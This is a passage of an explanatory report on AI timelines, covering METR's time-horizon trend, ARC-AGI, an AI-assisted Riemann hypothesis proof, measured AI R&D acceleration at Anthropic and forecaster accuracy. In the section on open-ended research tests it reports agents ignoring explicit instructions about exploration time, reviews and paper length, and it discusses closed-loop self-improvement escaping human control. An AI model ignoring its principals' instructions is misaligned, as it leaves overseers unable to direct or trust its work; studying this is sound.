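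METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, horizons that double at regular intervals form a straight line, which forecasters extend into the future.

### Extending the line

METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Growth then sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the group's early 2026 revision, puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

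Suppose the best model has a horizon of one hour. To reach a working month of 167 hours, the horizon has to double log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 times. That takes 52 months if it doubles every seven months and 30 months if it doubles every four, a difference of almost two years.

Models are now well past the one-hour mark. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who credits the figures to The Information. Counting the week as 40 hours gives these waiting times:

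| Growth in the 50% time horizon | Doublings | One every 7 months | One every 4 months | One every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour to a working month | 7.4 | 52 months | 30 months | 27 months |
| Working week to a working month | 2.1 | 14 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| Working week to a working year | 5.6 | 40 months | 23 months | 20 months |

At the current rate, models would reach a time horizon of one working month in mid-2027 and one working year in the summer of 2028. But the rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning and expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can easily use ten times as much, but one that already uses half cannot. November's figures don't show a slowdown yet.

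### How accurate the horizons are

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model solves some tasks and fails others. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest ones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the model's horizon as about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her colleague David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

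METR added much longer tasks for the November update, but most of the human times for them are estimates, because paying experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive. The figure of a working week is therefore rough.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for any one horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis to account for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the human times were systematically wrong, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast by a little over four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make the times for those tasks too short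 and might bias the trend.

Fithian (2026) questions whether equal steps on the chart represent equal progress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, extra length barely made tasks harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this range in about 2023 and 2024, so the chart probably exaggerates their progress in those years. This effect does not explain the fast growth since then, which has come on longer tasks.

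### Three objections and METR's answers

Critics most often object that the tasks are too narrow. METR agrees that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do everything a person can do in two hours. When it studied other fields, it found similar exponential growth from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is a hundredth as long as the one for software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or two years at the current rate. Narrowness would then mean only a delay if horizons in other fields are growing as fast as in software, but they may not be. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures but warned that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

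A success rate of 50% is also far below what most employers need. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that one broken task could distort the result. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours, the formula puts its 99% horizon at about 12 minutes. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike. Nobody has yet measured whether this is right, but if it is, 12 minutes would become eight hours in about 19 months, and unreliability would again only cause a delay.

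METR concedes most on the third objection, that real work is messy. Its tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. Most jobs involve other people, vague goals and knowledge that workers pick up over months. METR times people who start with none of that knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project may need far less time. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they succeed substantially less often when METR judges the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

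In the November update, METR therefore included tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and the researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar", whereas the best models' designs a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that he welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. The disagreement about AGI is now largely about this kind of work, but there are too few of these tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

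### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), which gives figures on how its agents handle research tasks assigned by its employees. The agents did worse on these than on METR's original tasks. They completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. These tasks all belong to the same profession, so a single time horizon leaves out large differences between tasks even within AI research.

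The author and investor Ramez Naam used these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that the usual forecasts are badly wrong. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' 80% horizons with those that METR's trend would predict for the same models. Faisal reports that the real horizons were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The predicted ones were 41 times as long for Google, or about 6 hours, and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

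Part of this gap comes from timing different people. If an outsider needs five times as long as an employee who knows the code, timing the employee makes the AI's horizon five times shorter, even though the AI's abilities are the same. Some of Naam's critics also pointed out that employees may have set impossible tasks. If one task in five is impossible, no AI can complete more than 80% of the set, so even a superb one would have an 80% horizon close to zero.

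Naam's finding about growth is harder to explain away because it compares OpenAI's figures with earlier ones from the same company. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. Four months is a short time, and another critic suggested that Anthropic, which has published less, may be well ahead. But if the slower growth continues, forecasts that extend METR's trend will give dates that are too early for ordinary research work, even if the trend itself is correct.

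### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Skeptics have sometimes claimed to find a limit that would remain even if test scores improved. The best-known recent case is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle, each of which could be made harder one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 and ten take 1,023. In another, pairs of people had to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who could be left with whom.

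On easy puzzles, the reasoning models did no better than ordinary LLMs. They were clearly better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy collapsed to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more, and giving them the correct procedure did not help. Marcus discussed the result under the title *A knockout blow for LLMs?*

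Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed a Claude model as co-author. He later wrote that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. He argued that the models had hit limits on answer length, and that some had written that they were stopping to save space. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, they handled 15 discs. He also pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong on versions of the river puzzle that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a three-person boat.

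The second criticism is correct, but it does not explain every failure. One Claude model had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The argument about length is weaker. At about ten tokens a move, listing the moves for ten discs takes roughly 10,000 tokens. The Claude models were allowed 64,000, so the list alone would not have exceeded the limit before 13 discs, and they failed well before that. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by a Spanish team (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. The models it tested solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles were solvable, but still had trouble at around eight discs.

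In November 2025 a team led by Elliot Meyerson solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used a small, cheap model, asked it for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. Current agents can also write and run the short program that Lawsen asked for. So Shojaee and colleagues had found a real weakness in how models of early 2025 carried out long procedures unaided, though a person with no pencil would also struggle to recite 1,023 moves. The weakness did not limit what people could build with those models, even at the time.

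### What happened when AI passed ARC-AGI

Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to resist systems that rely on memorized skill, so scores on them should be better evidence of progress toward AGI than most test scores. The scores barely moved for years, then rose very quickly, and Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize replaced the test twice.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
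| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Best contest entry | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | About 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 76%, or 88% with 172 times the computing power |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Reasoning models at launch | A few percent |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models at launch | Below 1% |

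For the second version, they removed puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of rules, and added ones in which several rules interact or a rule depends on context. They tested the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept the ones that at least two people solved within two attempts. They also began publishing the cost of each answer, because Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, and a system that needs thousands of dollars to solve a puzzle a child can do is not learning efficiently.

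The third version is a set of small video games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The scores below 1% are early results that predate the models of late 2026, so they don't show how well AI does on the test now.

The first version of Chollet's test lasted five years and the second eleven months. Someone who expects AGI soon can say that AI keeps passing the tests skeptics choose. Chollet can say that each new test, still easy for people, exposed a gap the last one had missed. Both can be right, but if AGI were close by Chollet's standard, the test's designers should find it increasingly hard to invent tests that ordinary people pass and AI fails, and they invented another in 2026.

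There is also some doubt about what the rising scores measured. In late 2025 the ARC Prize team noticed that a Gemini model's reasoning referred to the code that ARC-AGI uses for colors, though the code wasn't in the prompt. The model had evidently seen a lot of similar puzzles in training. It could not have memorized the answers, because the test puzzles are secret, but practice with the format would still have helped, as it does for people taking IQ tests. A score that improves through practice exaggerates how well the system would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

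### The mathematics of 2026

Famous open problems avoid that difficulty, because nobody has a solution that the model could have seen. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It is the claim that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and it implies that the number of primes below any large number stays very close to a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

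Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and the proof itself as Lean code, with no ordinary paper, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean checks each step but not whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about, so people had to check that part, as Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). They did so almost at once, and the day after the announcement two organizations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes a statement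 on the Lean community's blog expressing "full confidence" in it.

By his own account, Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof shows that AI can supply an essential idea in work at the highest level, but not that it would have found this proof alone. OpenAI's hundreds of results in October are better evidence of what AI can do without an expert's guidance, though none is as famous.

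These results refute the claim that LLMs can only recombine what people have already worked out, unless "recombine" is defined broadly enough to include what mathematicians do. They also count against Marcus's argument that neural networks fail on problems that aren't close to their training data. He could reply that Claude working with Lean is a neurosymbolic system, but then, as with Claude Code, the need for symbols is no reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

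Reliability remains open, because a checker makes an unreliable system look reliable. Suppose an AI finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a hundred. If the attempts are independent and Lean rejects all the bad ones, 500 attempts will produce at least one valid proof with a probability of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A tax adviser with the same success rate and no checker would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Even in mathematics, a proof can pass a check without anyone understanding it. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) points out that Alpöge's 17 million lines still need an explanation that people can follow.

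The proofs don't test learning on the job either. A good employee is worth much more after a year than after a week, because they have learned how the company works and which mistakes to avoid. METR's tasks leave out this kind of learning by design, and a mathematical problem contains everything needed to solve it. AI companies do not usually retrain a model on each customer's work. An agent can keep notes and read them later, but it is unclear how far notes can replace experience.

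These tests are even further from measuring physical skill. METR's tasks and Lean proofs are all done on a computer, so they don't test LeCun's view that AI lacks a model of the physical world. Definitions of AGI that cover only cognitive work may not require such a model, but AI Impacts' "every task" does, and so does the Metaculus question with the model Ferrari. Making hundreds of attempts and keeping the best is also much less practical for a robot, because every attempt takes real time and a failed one may break something.

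## Will AI speed up its own development?

AI could improve itself even if robots still couldn't assemble a model Ferrari, because AI research takes place on computers. If AI can take over that research, capabilities could jump suddenly, and AI could then work on robotics and its other weaknesses. If some other part of the work limits the speed of progress, AI will still improve, but the main argument for short timelines will no longer hold. The two camps now disagree about this question more than any other. Kokotajlo expects the jump soon, Erdil considers it unlikely, and Narayanan accepts that it could prove his framework wrong.

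Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserved the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. The company wrote that it had not built such a system and that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable. By that definition the loop has not started, but AI already does part of the research.

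### From faster coding to a self-sustaining loop

The argument for a runaway loop is that AI makes coding faster, which makes researchers more productive, which speeds up AI progress as a whole. The improved AI must then speed up research enough to keep the process going. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, because something else may limit the speed at each stage.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 hours. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole becomes faster by

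speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

which here is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6. Even if AI did its 80 hours instantly, 20 hours would remain, so the project could never go more than five times as fast.

| Share of the work AI cannot speed up | Speedup if the rest is 10 times faster | Speedup if the rest is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

Skeptics can point to the second row, where the fifth of the work that still needs humans limits the overall speedup. Risk researchers can point to the last column, where the ceiling rises from 5 to 100 as the human share falls from 20% to 1%. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from automating the last few tasks, and a modest effect today is weak evidence of how large that later effect would be.

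The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, according to one Anthropic researcher, staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. People who shift toward work that has become quicker can gain more than the formula predicts.

Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implied coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output. He assumed that a line of code was as useful as before. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, an eightfold rise in code is only a fourfold rise in work done. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. The studies of programmers on GitHub also found that much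 more code led to only slightly more finished software.

Doubling researchers' output does not double the pace of AI progress either, for reasons that Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out. If better algorithms supply half of AI progress, as AI 2027 estimated, and start to improve a times as fast while computing power grows as before, then

overall pace = 0.5 + 0.5 × a

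Algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because she is unsure how much of it AI caused.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter about equally, so without extra computing power, researchers have to work a² times as fast to make algorithms improve a times as fast. Doubling or tripling the rate of improvement therefore requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the speedup needed after several months is perhaps 10 times, which she compares to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day.

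Whether the loop sustains itself also depends on how quickly easy ideas run out. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the present one took 12 months to develop. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, the one after takes less than seven, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs three times as much work, the next takes 18 months and the one after takes 27, so progress slows even though AI is doing a growing share of the research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that in some economic models many years of progress happen within months, and that experts still disagreed significantly. At that time, nobody outside the AI companies had much data on how fast the companies' research was going.

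### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got that data for one company, Anthropic, in 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, details of training such as the computing power used, staff numbers and some of the company's forecasts. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

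They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and the team was not unanimous. The published part of the evidence is mostly an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of one that Epoch AI designed:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
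|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times |

A pace of 1.1 would hardly be an acceleration, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look bigger, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also acknowledged that the index could miss a slowdown on work that is hard to grade.

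Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI traced the acceleration it found in April to reasoning models. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part at Anthropic in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. But METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and guessed that by October 2026 AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

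The public cannot check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would need to judge whether the loop can sustain itself. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take METR's word for this.

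There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free access to the company's models. Anthropic could redact evidence but not change the conclusions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. However, METR admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

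In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The company might instead have wanted to look fast, because it was about to sell shares to the public.

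Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at a doubling of progress, plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

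In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa contrasts that figure with a twofold speedup in overall progress and concludes that feeling productive is not the same as building better models quickly. Cotra thinks the two figures are consistent, because she reasons that research labor must speed up about tenfold to double the pace of overall progress.

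Her reasoning makes the two numbers compatible, but it assumes the doubling and so cannot confirm it. The result is also very sensitive to the assumed figure. If AI caused all the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would imply a labor speedup of 2.6 to 25 under the formulas above, even before allowing for the loss of easy ideas.

### Where the figure of 1.7 comes from

METR's doubling includes causes other than AI. To compare it with their own forecasts, Lifland and colleagues needed AI's effect alone, which they put at 1.7 times the historical pace. That figure follows from METR's estimates if AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects and AI supplies 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

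2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Adding 80% of the extra pace to the old pace would give 1.8, so the choice of method makes little difference. The uncertainty comes from the 2 and the 80%, which are both METR's judgments.

Kokotajlo's version of the team's August model had given an effect this large less than a 4% chance. His estimates at the time implied that AI would be making programmers about 2.5 times as fast by November. Even if the rest of research had sped up as much as programming, Cotra's simple formulas would turn 2.5 into an overall pace of only

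0.5 + 0.5 × √2.5 ≈ 1.3

Lifland and colleagues cited a private estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI sped up research labor 1.7-fold. A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is a far bigger claim, because labor is only one input to progress. Under simple formulas that reflect this, researchers would have to work almost six times as fast to speed up progress that much. The team's model is more elaborate, but it also treats labor as only one input.

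Other specialists had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had forecast an overall speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In August the AI 2027 team had judged that real progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in their scenario. After METR's assessment, they calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

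When a model gives a result less than a 4% chance and the result seems to happen, either the model or the measurement is wrong. The team mostly assumed that the model was wrong. They looked for the fault, found several candidates and reached no firm conclusion. They could reasonably have doubted the measurement more, given how much METR's own figure changed with the assumptions. Still, METR's judgment rested partly on evidence that the team and others outside the assessment couldn't see, and which METR found more informative than the index.

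### Anthropic's automation chart and Narayanan's reply

In September 2026, before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic published its own figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions and how they divide their computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work. A chart showed how the share of tasks at several levels of automation had changed over time, with the highest, Level 5, still at 0%.

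Some readers extrapolated the trends. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Todd calculated that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

Narayanan replied that month on Substack. He welcomed the chart but denied that it showed anyone was close to an intelligence explosion. In his view, its readers were treating several different things as one:

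- **Delegating a task.** A researcher asks Claude to run an experiment, then checks and corrects the result.
- **Automating a task.** Claude runs the experiment well enough that nobody has to check it.
- **Automating a process.** AI also chooses the experiments, decides what the results mean and settles what to do next.
- **Faster progress.** The models improve sooner as a result, which does not follow merely because the laboratory runs more experiments.

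Even faster progress is not yet recursive self-improvement, he added, and recursive self-improvement need not lead to an explosion.

His main evidence came from software engineering. A year earlier, people had expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. He wrote that AI now does this on many teams, but they still need engineers, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He expected no sudden change in AI research either, even as the line for Level 4 approached 100%.

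He also described a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists publish more while science as a whole advances more slowly by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all consult similar models will tend to have similar ideas. He thought it was too early to tell whether this would hurt the AI companies.

His argument depends on the work that AI does not take over. He expects people to hand over anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the work in between, which is hard to define but essential. This work is the 20% in the bottleneck formula. But his own account suggests that share will shrink as people learn to specify more of the work, and if it fell to 5%, research could go 20 times as fast. His argument holds only if the share stays large or new human work appears as quickly as AI takes over the old. Experience in software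 engineering supports him so far, though coding agents have been widely used for only a short time.

Narayanan considers this human bottleneck desirable because it gives people chances to notice problems and intervene. He thinks fully closed-loop self-improvement could destroy that control, and that regulators should target it rather than a fixed amount of computing power. His view here is close to that of risk researchers who fear such a loop, although he thinks it is much further away than they do.

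METR's later assessment bears on his fourth distinction. If METR is right, heavy use of AI has coincided with faster progress at Anthropic, at least on tasks with clear answers. The assessment does not undermine the third distinction, since METR also reported that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training.

### Testing agents on open-ended research

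*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 paper by Narayanan and Kapoor's team, tests this kind of autonomy directly. Some earlier tests give agents narrow tasks with checkable answers, which leaves out the open-ended part of research. Others send AI-written papers to peer reviewers, who are overworked and inconsistent. The team instead gave an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper and asked that paper's authors to grade the result. The team calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows the original study.

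AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test based on two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, in which AI agents did poorly. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterward. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews from an AI tool and how long the paper should be.

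An agent that cannot abandon a failing approach is poorly suited to running a laboratory. But two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer answers that resemble their own. Newer models have also come out since July. Narayanan himself set these failures aside in his September reply because he thought developers might overcome them in the near future.

The risk researchers can answer with Cotra's argument that AI can speed up research without doing it alone, although she was not replying to these tests. A person can choose the direction and notice when to change course while AI does the programming and runs the experiments. The agents' failures are therefore compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace. They matter more for what happens next, because a company that needs people to redirect its agents still has a human bottleneck. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw "signs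 of life", early indications that AI might soon contribute to training without people redirecting it.

### What to look for in 2027

The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of METR's assessment, read alongside Anthropic's chart. If Claude comes to lead most of the research and the pace climbs well above 2 while staff and training compute grow as before, that would strongly support the risk researchers, because the bottleneck would be easing. If Claude leads most of the research but the pace falls back toward its old level, Narayanan would have been right that automating tasks does not by itself speed up progress.

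If the pace stayed at about 2, the result would be harder to interpret. It would fit Narayanan's prediction of no sudden change and count against forecasts of a rapid takeoff. But by Cotra's reasoning, AI would have to contribute more and more just to hold that pace, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find.

More shadow evaluations would test the human bottleneck. If agents dropped a failing idea unprompted and produced work the original authors would have been glad to publish, that would support the risk researchers' view, especially if Level 5 on Anthropic's chart had also risen above zero. Continued failure by much stronger models would support Narayanan's. But Amodei has called on the industry to slow down, and Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies agree. Flat figures in 2027 would therefore be evidence of a bottleneck only if the companies were still developing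 AI as fast as they could.

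## Whose short-term predictions have come true?

Events in 2027 will test current forecasts, but the dates of many older ones have already passed. Only predictions with a date and a checkable outcome can be scored fairly, which rules out much of what both camps have said. Marcus's best-known headline, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (2022), gave no date, and nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction this century until the century ends.

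Many forecasters gave probabilities, so their accuracy depends on how much probability they put on the actual outcome. If an event happened, a forecaster who had given it a 30% chance did worse than one who had given it 60%, but wasn't simply wrong.

### Three groups of forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether forecasters who were accurate about the next few years held any particular view about extinction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve.

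The institute's LEAP panel began in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Narayanan co-wrote the paper, so not everyone involved expects AGI soon.

In the AI 2025 survey by a project called AI Digest, 421 people, most of them early in their careers, predicted what would happen by the end of that year. Their views were much closer to those of the risk researchers. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

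| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Chance of AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | Won in July 2025 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% | Won in July 2025 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | 31% | 41% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
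| LEAP experts, 2025 | Chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% | Solved in September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
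| AI 2025 survey | Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| AI 2025 survey | Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test | 88% | 81% |
| AI 2025 survey | Best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 62% | 82% |
| AI 2025 survey | OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's combined annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30 billion |

### What the tournament showed

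AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school students. The experts had given this 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. They also gave higher probabilities to the actual results on three questions about benchmark scores. Across the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. If the questions were independent, multiplying the four probability ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results can be explained by LLMs improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

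Across all resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups clearly beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The experts did better on AI because they expected technology to advance faster, not because they had a better way of forecasting, and the same expectation hurt them on climate technology. For example, machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

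The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the experts put it at 3%, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. But among individual participants, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Many of the 38 questions were about subjects such as bioweapons and hydrogen, so a participant's overall score is a poor measure of their judgment about AI. The experts also may not have known much more about AI risk than the superforecasters did. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who thought he knew as much about it as any of the experts he dealt with.

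### Where LEAP went wrong

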